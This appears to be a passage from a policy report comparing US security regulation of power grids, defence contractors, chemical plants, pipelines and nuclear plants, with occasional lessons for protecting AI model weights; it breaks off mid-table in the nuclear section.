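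In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring inside the more important networks. In June 2024 NERC submitted one that required companies to look for unusual activity, keep the relevant data and stop intruders from altering or deleting it. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved the standard but found it too narrow, because it left out computers outside the protected network that manage logins and access to buildings. An attacker who controls one of these may be able to enter the protected network as a trusted user. FERC cited a simulated attack in which a team from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, got into an organisation's network through a compromised login server. Weak monitoring helped the team escape notice.

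Five industry associations opposed the extension. They said companies lacked the money, equipment and staff, and that more monitoring would bury analysts in false alarms. They wanted NERC to study first whether the extension was needed. NERC supported the extension but asked FERC to specify which connections it covered. FERC clarified the scope and gave NERC 12 months to revise the standard. This is a fairly good example of the system working as intended, since the industry supplied a workable draft and the regulator noticed a serious omission.

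The process was slow, though. NERC submitted the revision in June 2026, and FERC approved it on 10 August without opposition. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, the original standard takes effect in October 2028 for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems at control centres. The deadlines for other medium-impact systems and for the added computers run until October 2031, more than eight and a half years after FERC's first order.

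NERC took 17 months to draft the original standard, and FERC took another 12 to approve it. NERC then spent about a year on the revision. Companies have most of the remaining time to prepare, since even the first deadline comes more than three years after FERC approved the original standard. Some delay is reasonable because equipment in a power plant may run for decades, and installing monitoring carelessly could interrupt supply. A standard for model weights that took as long would take effect after developers had replaced their models several times.

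The virtual machine rules also took years. The existing standards assumed companies kept hardware and software on site, as FERC explained when it proposed the change. NERC asked for approval in July 2024 and got it in March 2026, but the rules don't take effect until April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The federal government has regulated pipeline security much faster through emergency orders.

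### More protection for small sites

NERC addressed GAO's concern about coordinated attacks by strengthening the rules for low-impact systems. FERC had already approved rules on suppliers' remote access to these systems in March 2023 (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). In March 2026, about six and a half years after GAO's recommendation, FERC approved wider protections. Companies must verify the identity of everyone who logs in remotely, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or from systems with outside connections.

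FERC estimated that the paperwork would cost about $15,000 per company over three years. It expected each of the 406 small companies affected to spend about another $19,000 to implement the standard. These are modest sums for a power company, and they pay for fairly basic protection.

Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the protection was too basic. Haddad objected that companies had to detect an intruder but had no explicit duty to remove one. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has hidden inside American infrastructure networks, as an example of what can happen when companies detect an intruder but do not respond. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and barriers to stop intruders from moving between systems. FERC acknowledged the gap but did not add the requirements, noting that companies already needed incident response plans.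 It encouraged NERC to work on better guidance.

### A raised floor or minimum compliance

Critics of the CIP standards complain that they reward paperwork. Auditors rely on a company's documents to judge compliance, and power companies told GAO that they spent significant time working out what the standards meant. Interpretation and record-keeping leave staff less time to look for intruders. Some critics also think the requirements are too weak. A complaint to FERC, published by Secure the Grid (2020), cited GAO's finding that the standards fell short of federal guidance and argued that the rules on suppliers did not match a presidential order on grid security.

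Defenders of the standards say they set a minimum level of security, and the change in coverage supports this claim. In 2008 most companies could declare that they had no critical assets and so avoid most of the requirements. Now all 1,673 registered companies have to meet at least the rules for low-impact systems. FERC reported in 2024 that most of the protections its auditors examined met the requirements, and its staff reached the same conclusion in 2026. But FERC audits only a few companies each year, and the 2026 audits also found the plants that had operated outside the rules.

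None of this shows how much safer the grid has become. According to GAO, cyberattacks had reportedly caused no power outages in the United States as of 2019, though they had disrupted grids abroad. That record is weak evidence that the standards work, because a foreign government may break into a grid and wait years before using its access. GAO had also found that the industry lacked good measures of whether security spending improved the security of smart grid systems, which use digital technology to manage electricity. Simulated attacks on a sample of utilities, before and after a new standard took effect, would be much better evidence than the compliance record.

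## US defence contractors: from self-assessment to outside certification

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can write security rules into its suppliers' contracts because it is their customer, so it doesn't need a regulator like FERC to set them. It has a lot to protect, because contractors keep designs, test results and maintenance manuals for its weapons on their own networks. Much of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government considers sensitive but does not classify.

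Foreign states have stolen military data from US defence contractors. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors. In early 2018, according to American officials, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The contractor had kept the files on an unclassified network.

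### A contract clause and 110 controls

DoD began with a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. DFARS is the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Under the clause, a contractor that holds CUI must follow NIST SP 800-171, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and impose the same duties on subcontractors that receive the data. SP 800-171 is a shorter counterpart to SP 800-53 for organisations outside government. The edition DoD uses has 110 controls. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to put them in place, and DoD accepted their word that they had done so.

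Since late 2020 contractors have also had to score themselves. A firm starts at 110 and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 points for each missing control, with the largest deductions for the controls that matter most. For example, a firm loses 5 points if it doesn't use multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. If it also gives staff more access than their jobs require (3 points) and doesn't lock idle computers (1 point), its score is 101.

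Despite that seemingly good score, a thief with one stolen password could log in and read files that the password's owner had no need to see. Another firm could score 101 by missing nine minor controls, and would probably be harder to steal from. The possible deductions total far more than 110, so a firm with many gaps scores below zero.

### The 2019 audit

Before DoD introduced the score, its Office of Inspector General had checked some contractors in person. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the office picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with DoD contracts worth $1 million or more. It excluded 17 whose contracts had expired or who held no CUI on their own networks, assessed the other nine, and returned to a tenth firm it had criticised a year earlier.

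The auditors found mostly basic weaknesses at the nine firms. Among other things, firms had failed to use multifactor authentication or strong passwords, to find and fix known vulnerabilities, to protect CUI on removable media, or to limit staff to the systems their duties required. The firms had promised to do most of this when they took on contracts with the clause. Firms did not yet have to file scores, so the auditors had none to compare with their findings.

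Nine firms are a small sample, and the auditors did not choose them at random. But if half of all contractors had been fully compliant, a random sample of nine would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including none of them. Inside Defense reports that a separate inspector general audit found similar failings at contractors doing military research.

DoD's own offices also did badly. They had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved CUI or mark the documents that contained it, and a small supplier can hardly protect sensitive files properly if nobody has told it which ones they are. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly.

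The auditors also wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The deputy chief information officer replied that federal rules on CUI prevented DoD from requiring this. The auditors disagreed, and the DoD Office of Inspector General still lists two of the audit's recommendations as open.

### Three levels of certification

Congress was by then dissatisfied with the arrangement. In the defence act for 2020, it told DoD to develop a consistent framework for its suppliers' security (Federal Register, 2024). The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, published in 2020, had five levels and would have required nearly every contractor to get an outside certificate, even those that held no CUI.

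DoD scaled back CMMC in November 2021 after complaints about the cost. The new version, CMMC 2.0, had three levels and let many more firms assess themselves. It also allowed waivers for some requirements, according to Holland & Knight's *Pentagon Strips Down CMMC Program to Streamline Industry Cyber Assessments* (2021).

| Level | Information the firm holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
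| 1 | Routine contract information that is not public | 15 basic controls | The firm, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 controls of SP 800-171 | The firm itself for some contracts, an outside assessor for most, every three years |
| 3 | CUI on the most sensitive programmes | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years |

A firm that needs an outside Level 2 certificate hires an approved assessment company. The Cyber AB (2026), a non-profit, accredits these companies and enforces their code of conduct. A separate organisation, ISACA, certifies the individual assessors. DoD's own assessment centre examines the assessment companies, which have to meet the 110 controls themselves. This arrangement is more careful than the one for payment card scans, but the contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, so the assessor still has a reason to be lenient.

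A firm that narrowly misses Level 2 can get a conditional certificate if it scores at least 88 points and has a written plan for the missing controls, which it must finish within 180 days. It generally cannot postpone a control worth more than 1 point, which partly corrects the weakness of a single score. In the example above, the firm without multifactor authentication would therefore fail despite its 101 points, while the firm with nine minor gaps could usually pass on condition that it closed them.

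### A slow start, then a suspension

The final rule for the programme came out in October 2024 (McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026), almost three years after the announcement of CMMC 2.0. DoD needed another rule before it could put the requirement into contracts. In September 2025 it was still telling its contracting officers not to use the clause left over from the 2020 version (Friedman, *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020*, 2025).

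Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) sets out the planned timetable. From 10 November 2025, contracts could require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Some contracts would require outside assessments for Level 2 a year later, and government assessments for Level 3 from November 2027. By November 2028, every contract would require one of the three levels.

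Only the self-assessments started on time. On 13 July 2026 DoD suspended the second phase and all later milestones, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. The announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blames CMMC for "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. A memo of 3 September went further, ordering contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as from open invitations to bid, according to MeriTalk, a trade news outlet.

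The second phase therefore did not begin in November 2026. In late October the task force had only outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Contractors must still follow the 110 controls and assess themselves, and DoD says it will inspect selected firms.

Some of the pressure to get certified now comes from other companies. In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, 78.2% of contractors said they were continuing towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with DoD, were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* quotes a Redspin executive who thinks a prime contractor's deadline may matter more to a supplier than DoD's. Redspin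 has a financial interest in that view, but a supplier that depends on one large customer can't easily refuse its terms.

### Too few assessors

Contractors had earned about 2,000 Level 2 certificates by August 2026, according to the Cyber AB. DoD had estimated that about 76,000 firms would need one (Pillsbury 2026). So fewer than 3% had been certified three months before November, although the timetable did not require all of them to finish by then.

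Since a certificate lasts three years, assessors would eventually have to complete about 25,000 assessments a year, about 20 times their average pace since early 2025. The Cyber AB counted just over 1,100 certified assessors. If they worked in pairs, each pair would have to finish almost one assessment a week. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who thought the programme needed thousands of assessment companies, when it had about 100. They blamed the shortage for long waits and high fees.

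The Cyber AB replies that the programme was growing steadily and would have had enough capacity by the end of 2028. That may be right, but DoD's changes of course made it harder to build that capacity. A company has to train staff and pass its own assessment before it can sell assessments, and that investment is risky when DoD has already redesigned the programme once and may do so again. Assessors for model weights would face the same problem if a government announced a standard and then hesitated to enforce it.

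### Fraud cases and whistleblowers

While outside assessments are on hold, DoD depends more on the False Claims Act, an American Civil War law that punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. A contractor that takes payment while misstating its security can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm can't escape liability by avoiding the facts.

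A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and receive between 15% and 30% of the proceeds. This matters because an engineer inside the company often knows about missing controls that a DoD official would not see from the score. In the compliance inequality, the law raises both the fine and the chance of being caught.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, agreed to a $4.6 million settlement in March 2025. It had reported a security score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The whistleblower received $851,000.

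In May, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had worked on 29 defence contracts using an internal system that lacked the required controls. The whistleblower, a former director of engineering, received about $1.5 million.

*DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026) notes that the suspension does not affect these cases, because contractors must meet the 110 controls with or without CMMC. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) argues that accurate self-assessment now matters more, because a signed statement of compliance is a representation to the government. In 2021, a lawyer at Holland & Knight warned contractors of much the same danger.

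The law has limits as a security measure, though. It punishes false statements, so a firm that honestly reports a poor score has not committed fraud. It is also slow. MORSECORP paid more than four years after filing the false score, and a thief could have copied everything on its network in the meantime.

### Small suppliers and the cost

DoD justified the suspension with estimates from the federal Small Business Administration, which put the cost at $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside certificate and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Either cost is a serious reason for a machine shop with a few million dollars in sales to stop taking defence work.

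If the two estimates are comparable, however, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. DoD's earlier estimate was much lower, between $104,670 and $117,768 per firm, largely because it left out the cost of the 110 controls. DoD reasoned that contractors already had a duty to meet them. Part of the complaint about certification is therefore about the clause that imposed that duty, and some firms may be discovering the cost only now because they never fully complied before.

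The Cyber AB says that about 80% of assessment companies are small businesses and that they met the same standard. This comparison favours its case, since these companies work in security and can expect to earn the money back from clients. Its own experience is more persuasive. Its staff assessed themselves first, then went through a practice assessment and an official one, both of which were much more rigorous. The Cyber AB says security staff are reluctant to report gaps to their bosses, who may treat each gap as a failure by the staff. This is a candid account for an accreditation body to give, although the Cyber AB does have an interest in outside assessment.

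It also agrees with contractors that the standard produces too much paperwork. It says most of the documents it had to write added little security, and that it tailored some to the wording assessors look for. It found multifactor authentication, limited access, monitoring and prompt patching the most useful measures. The 2019 auditors had found weaknesses in all four.

Opinion on the suspension is divided, roughly according to people's interests. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of some 1,100 responses to the review favoured it (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Many respondents would have had to pay for certification. Arrington, who used to hold Davies's post, argues against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the government,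 had called in-person independent audits "a fundamental necessity".

Two sets of audits, the fraud cases and the Cyber AB's account of itself are fairly strong evidence that self-attestation failed. The evidence that DoD needs to certify all 76,000 firms is weaker. DoD could instead let small firms attest, then inspect a random sample at short notice and publish the results. The Cyber AB says the government cannot build an audit force large enough to do the whole job, but sampling would not need one that large. If DoD inspected 5% of firms a year, a firm that lied for five years would have about a 23% chance of being inspected, and would risk triple damages if caught.

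DoD also has less bargaining power than a card network. Mitch and colleagues observe that purchasing conditions bind only firms that choose to sell to the government, and that strict conditions may put firms off. A software company with plenty of private customers can give up defence contracts more easily than a shop can stop accepting cards, and so could a frontier developer. Cloud companies face a similar choice under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves their services for government use.

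### Would the 110 controls stop a state?

The controls would make it harder for a state to hack a contractor. State hackers use stolen passwords and old vulnerabilities when those are enough, and the 2019 audit suggests that they were enough at many contractors. A firm that properly meets all 110 controls has closed the easiest ways in, and an attacker who still gets in should find it harder to move around unnoticed.

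But SP 800-171 describes fairly ordinary good practice. It does not require a firm to hire skilled people to attack its network, and a certificate issued once every three years can go out of date quickly, as the yearly payment card certificates did. Davies made the same criticism of CMMC, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". She also complained that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a supplier's production line, which an attacker might want to stop.

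The state agencies at SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale have the staff and time to look for undiscovered vulnerabilities, break in through a software supplier or recruit an employee. A firm could score 110 and still have no good defence against any of these methods.

NIST wrote SP 800-172 for this kind of attacker. It assumed that a skilled intruder may already be inside, and concentrated on finding intruders and limiting what they can reach. The 24 requirements that CMMC takes from it for Level 3 include a security team on duty around the clock, regular searches for hidden intruders and a penetration test at least once a year. Firms must also isolate important systems from the rest of the network. These requirements are much closer to what a developer would need to protect model weights from a state.

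DoD designed Level 3 of CMMC with state hackers in mind, planned it for a small minority of contractors, and put it near the end of the timetable. The suspension also covers Level 3 assessments, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), so they have no start date.

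## Chemical plants and pipelines: industry programmes, emergency orders and a law that lapsed

The Department of Defense suspended its own certification programme. Federal security rules for American chemical plants ended in July 2023 because Congress let the law behind them expire, although the industry wanted to keep it. Pipeline companies, by contrast, had only voluntary guidelines until May 2021, when a ransomware attack disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. The first binding order followed within three weeks.

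### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme began with pollution and safety. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at a careless firm also hurt the reputations of careful ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

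The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. An association of AI developers might face the same limits.

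### Did members clean up faster?

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used the yearly emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members were about a tenth of the firms but owned about a third of the facilities.

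The researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit each year, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

For example, suppose similar plants normally emit 100 units and one plant emits 130. A year later the norm has fallen to 80 and the plant emits 110. The plant has cut its pollution, but it is still 30 units above the norm, so it has not improved relative to its peers.

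On this measure, members started dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

The evidence that members improved no faster than non-members is stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, as membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not measure other things the codes covered, such as emergency planning.

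King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A firm could join for the reputation and skip the work, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from a firm that had made an effort. In their account, poor performers may join to hide among better ones, or members may do less once they have joined. The evidence for the first explanation is fairly weak. Many of the dirty firms of 1990 had presumably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, and they found no later rush of dirty firms joining. Low effort by existing members fits the results better.

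They concluded that an industry programme probably needs well-informed outsiders who can punish members, and gave the example of the nuclear industry's association, which was backed by a federal regulator. They also noted that their study depended on public emissions reports, so a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers file no comparable public reports on their security.

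### A security code for members only

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, extended Responsible Care to security. The student newspaper Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that the industry responded to the research by pointing to a "new mandatory security program with third-party verification". King and Lenox had found that Responsible Care lacked outside checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits their research with helping to improve the programme.

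The security code still applied only to members. If they owned about a third of chemical facilities, as in the 1990s, most sites had no duty to follow it. This is a bigger problem for security than for pollution, because a terrorist who finds one plant well guarded can attack another, whereas every ton of emissions that a member avoids is a gain whatever other plants do.

### How the federal rules worked

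In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate high-risk chemical sites. DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007, and its agency CISA later ran the programme.

A company first compared its stock with a list of more than 300 chemicals, including chlorine and ammonia. If it held more than a set quantity of any of them at a set concentration, it had to tell the government. Officials then calculated a risk score from the likely consequences of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the threat from terrorists, and put high-risk sites into one of four tiers. About 3,200 of the country's 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals counted as high-risk in 2023, according to GAO's September 2026 review, *Chemical Security*. Owners could not declare themselves unimportant, as power companies had done under the first grid rules. But Congress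 exempted some sites, including public water systems, regardless of what they held.

Each high-risk site wrote a security plan to meet 18 outcome-based standards on matters such as fencing, access, background checks and computer security. The computer security standard required sites to deter sabotage, for instance by keeping unauthorised people out of the systems that control chemical processes, but let sites choose how. Once officials had approved a plan, inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check that the site was following it. They found problems such as intrusion alarms that nobody monitored and missing background checks, and CISA could order corrections.

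Outcome-based rules need expert supervision, and CFATS did not provide enough of it for cybersecurity. In May 2020 GAO reported that the guidance on meeting the standards dated from May 2009 and that the programme had no process for reviewing it regularly. The guidance was written before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, became public in 2010. Even if the required outcome stays the same for a decade, advice on achieving it has to be updated as hackers' methods change.

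GAO also found that the programme did not systematically track its inspectors' cybersecurity training or skills and lacked readily available data on how much each site relied on computers. Managers therefore could not easily match the most expert inspectors to the sites that needed them. In 2018 GAO had asked DHS to measure how much the programme reduced sites' vulnerability, but DHS had not satisfied this request by April 2020.

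DHS accepted all six of GAO's 2020 recommendations. CISA carried out one by setting up a process to review the guidance. GAO closed the other five as "no longer valid" in January 2025, because the law authorising CFATS had expired.

### What stopped in July 2023

Congress had never made CFATS permanent. It renewed the programme for four years in 2014 and for 15 months in January 2019, and in July 2020 the Senate passed a three-year extension, according to Security Magazine's *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS* (2020). In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for two more years. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023), and senators left for their summer break without voting. The programme's authority ran out on 27 July.

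According to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency stopped inspecting companies the next day and could no longer make them report their chemicals or follow their security plans. It could only encourage them to keep their protections in place.

Checks against the government's terrorist watchlist stopped too. CISA had been continuously checking about 500,000 people with access to sensitive parts of chemical sites, and over the life of the programme it found 13 who were on the list. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list. The checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each match, not counting the companies' own costs. That seems cheap given what a terrorist could do inside a chemical plant, though being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack.

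Many of the regulated companies wanted the rules back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to pass the House bill, and the American Chemistry Council made the same request in *Congress Must Act*, citing the watchlist checks and the government's help with cyber threats. Companies told GAO that they had known their CISA contacts for years and could discuss weaknesses candidly, without fear of punishment. Inspectors can evidently also be useful advisers, at least to firms that want to be secure.

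Since the law lapsed, each company has decided for itself how much security it needs. Nobody has good figures on how many have cut back, and the lapse also ended the data collection that might have shown whether the rules mattered. CISA has not assessed the effects, and GAO could not use the old inspection records because CISA no longer keeps them in a readily accessible form.

CISA still offers a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but has dropped most of the programme's on-site assessments. The agency had 214 active staff supporting chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later. Those who left included veterans with expertise in the field. If Congress revived the law, CISA would have to rebuild much of this workforce before it could inspect 3,200 sites again.

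Congress had not restored CFATS when GAO published its review in September 2026, more than three years after the lapse. One proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee would have set aside $70 million to run the programme. GAO recommended that CISA at least give companies a voluntary way to check staff against the watchlist. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

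### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and had a small staff working on pipelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that TSA did not track which companies followed the guidelines. TSA therefore didn't know how many companies ignored them, and it had no power to punish those that did.

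In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The intruders got in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that had no multifactor authentication. The company shut down its 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, and drivers in several states queued for petrol.

TSA issued its first order to critical pipeline operators before the end of the month. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their own weaknesses. TSA could move quickly because Congress had given it the power to do so in 2001. TSA explains in a later version of the order that the law lets it act immediately, without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis, when transport security requires it. Power companies, by contrast, had followed voluntary rules for nearly four decades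 before Congress made the rules binding.

### The first detailed order and its replacement

In July 2021, TSA issued a second order, which required specific technical measures. Oil and gas groups complained that it ignored differences in how pipelines operate and use technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. The complaint had substance. A computer that controls pumps may have to run day and night, so it can't be restarted overnight for an update the way an office laptop can. A faulty update could also stop the flow of fuel, which is the harm the order was meant to prevent. Public comment might have exposed such problems before the order took effect, but TSA had skipped it to save time.

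In July 2022 TSA replaced the order with one that focused on results. Operators had to keep intruders from moving between office networks and pipeline controls, restrict access, watch for attacks and fix known flaws, but they could propose their own methods in a plan for TSA to approve.

Suppose a manufacturer announces a serious flaw in the software at a pumping station. A prescriptive order might set a deadline for installing the update, even if that means shutting the station down. Under the newer approach, the operator could disconnect the affected computer from other networks and install the update during the next planned shutdown. A later version of the order requires updates to follow the operator's own documented, risk-based method, according to a summary by Dragos (2025), a company that sells industrial cybersecurity.

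That is more sensible for pipelines, but it gives a careless operator more room to delay, so TSA has to be able to tell a good reason for waiting from a poor one. Later versions also require operators to have a plan for auditing their own security measures, and SecurityWeek reports that they must test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year. An executive at Dragos praised the flexibility, though his company sells products that help operators comply.

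The 2022 revision came about a year after the order it replaced, which is very fast compared with rule changes for the power grid. TSA's experience suggests that an emergency order can work if the agency treats it as a first draft and corrects it soon. An agency may be wise to start with duties that are hard to get wrong, such as reporting incidents, and to consult engineers before requiring changes to their systems. The same sequence would suit AI developers, whose computing clusters also differ from one another and change often.

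### Temporary orders and the permanent rule

TSA has kept the pipeline orders in force by renewing them. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) records a one-year extension from May 2023, and further extensions followed. In a January 2026 notice, TSA was still seeking approval to collect the information it needed to continue the detailed requirements. By June 2026 it had issued more than 20 cybersecurity orders for pipelines and railways.

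In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule, which it said would build on its work with the industry (TSA (2024)). The rule would cover about 293 transport operators, including 115 pipeline systems. Pipeline operators would have to evaluate their security every year, get TSA's approval for a plan to improve it and use independent assessors. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, or an average of about $730,000 a year per operator, although bus companies would have much less to do than pipeline operators and railways.

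The public had until February 2025 to comment, but TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026, five years after the Colonial attack. The Congressional Research Service says President Trump's instructions to reduce regulation could narrow the rule or delay it further.

The temporary pipeline orders have one advantage over CFATS, which is that TSA can renew them without a vote in Congress. TSA's power to issue orders has no expiry date. Congress did set one for the government's power to regulate chemical sites, so a single senator's objection could help end that power. But an administrator who disliked the pipeline orders could end them by not renewing them. A permanent rule would be harder to remove, because TSA would normally have to propose the repeal and invite public comment first.

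## Nuclear plants: a defined attacker and mock attacks

Chemical companies and pipeline operators had to persuade inspectors that their security plans were good enough. Owners of American nuclear power plants have to do the same, but their guards must also fight off a mock attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, decides how strong an attacker the guards must be able to defeat. It calls this attacker the design basis threat.

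### An attacker written into the rules

The design basis threat includes the number of attackers and their training, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC keeps the details secret because an attacker who knew them could bring a few more people than the guards expected.

The attacker's general outline is public. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. The NRC made the attacker stronger in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and revised the public rule in 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed the main changes. Plants must expect one or more teams that attack from different directions, arrive by land or water and are willing to die. An insider may help them, and they may combine a vehicle bomb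 with an assault. The public rule also includes a cyberattack.

Nuclear power plants have to prevent sabotage that could release radiation. Two private factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also prevent its theft, because a thief could use it to make a bomb. These factories are the closer parallel to an AI developer guarding its weights.

The rules also limit an owner's duties. A plant need not defend itself against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government; that is the government's job. The Congressional Research Service (2008) mentions an old fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. RAND's security levels for model weights also start from a defined attacker, but the top two levels cover state hackers.

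### Who decides how strong the attacker is

After September 2001, NRC's threat specialists recommended a stronger attacker. They then asked for comments from the industry, which objected to certain weapons, and from others, and changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence, but GAO found that the process made it look as if NRC had based them on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against. GAO did not find that the industry had dictated the result, and the number of attackers generally matched the specialists' advice.

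*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee* was much harsher. Brian, who ran the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), accused the NRC of letting the industry lobby its security staff for lower standards. POGO's strongest evidence concerned the two uranium factories, which had permission to store 50 tonnes between them. Its *GAO Report* objects that they prepared for about half as many attackers as government sites with the same material did, and for less lethal weapons. A thief has no reason to bring a smaller team to a private site, so the threat alone can hardly explain the gap.

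The reply is that a private company can't be expected to fight an army. It can't intercept a terrorist group's messages or shoot down an airliner, and the law has also limited the weapons its guards can use. In 2003 GAO pointed out that federal law generally barred plant guards from using automatic weapons, which terrorists would probably have. In 2005 Congress let NRC authorise heavier weapons.

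Both sides can be right, because the strength of the likely attackers is a separate question from how much of the defence the owner should provide. Suppose the specialists think 20 attackers are plausible and a plant's guards can handle 12. If NRC tells those who need to know that the threat is 20 attackers, someone in government has to plan for the difference. If it writes 12 into the rule, the difference is hidden and nobody has to plan for it. NRC did later separate the two questions somewhat. According to GAO, NRC's threat specialists now give managers an initial assessment before anyone asks the industry for comments, and a different branch evaluates those comments.

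### How a mock attack works

NRC calls its mock attacks force-on-force exercises. Under the procedure it used in 2025, NRC inspectors spent two separate weeks at each plant.

In the planning week they toured the site, studied the owner's defence plan and talked through possible attacks in tabletop drills. With advice from US Special Operations Command, they designed attacks on the weak points they had found. Each attack had a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor's core or expose its spent fuel.

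The inspectors then left for two weeks while the mock attackers rehearsed and the owner prepared the people who would control the exercise. The owner could object to any part of the plan that seemed unrealistic or went beyond the design basis threat.

During the exercise week, the attackers tried to reach the target set and pretend to destroy it. Both sides fired blanks and wore laser equipment that registered hits. A second guard force stayed out of the exercise and protected the real plant. NRC tells plants about the exercises in advance partly because they need two guard forces.

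For example, suppose either of two pumps can keep a reactor cool. The attackers have to disable both, so the two pumps form a target set. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines four possible results, which would apply as follows:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
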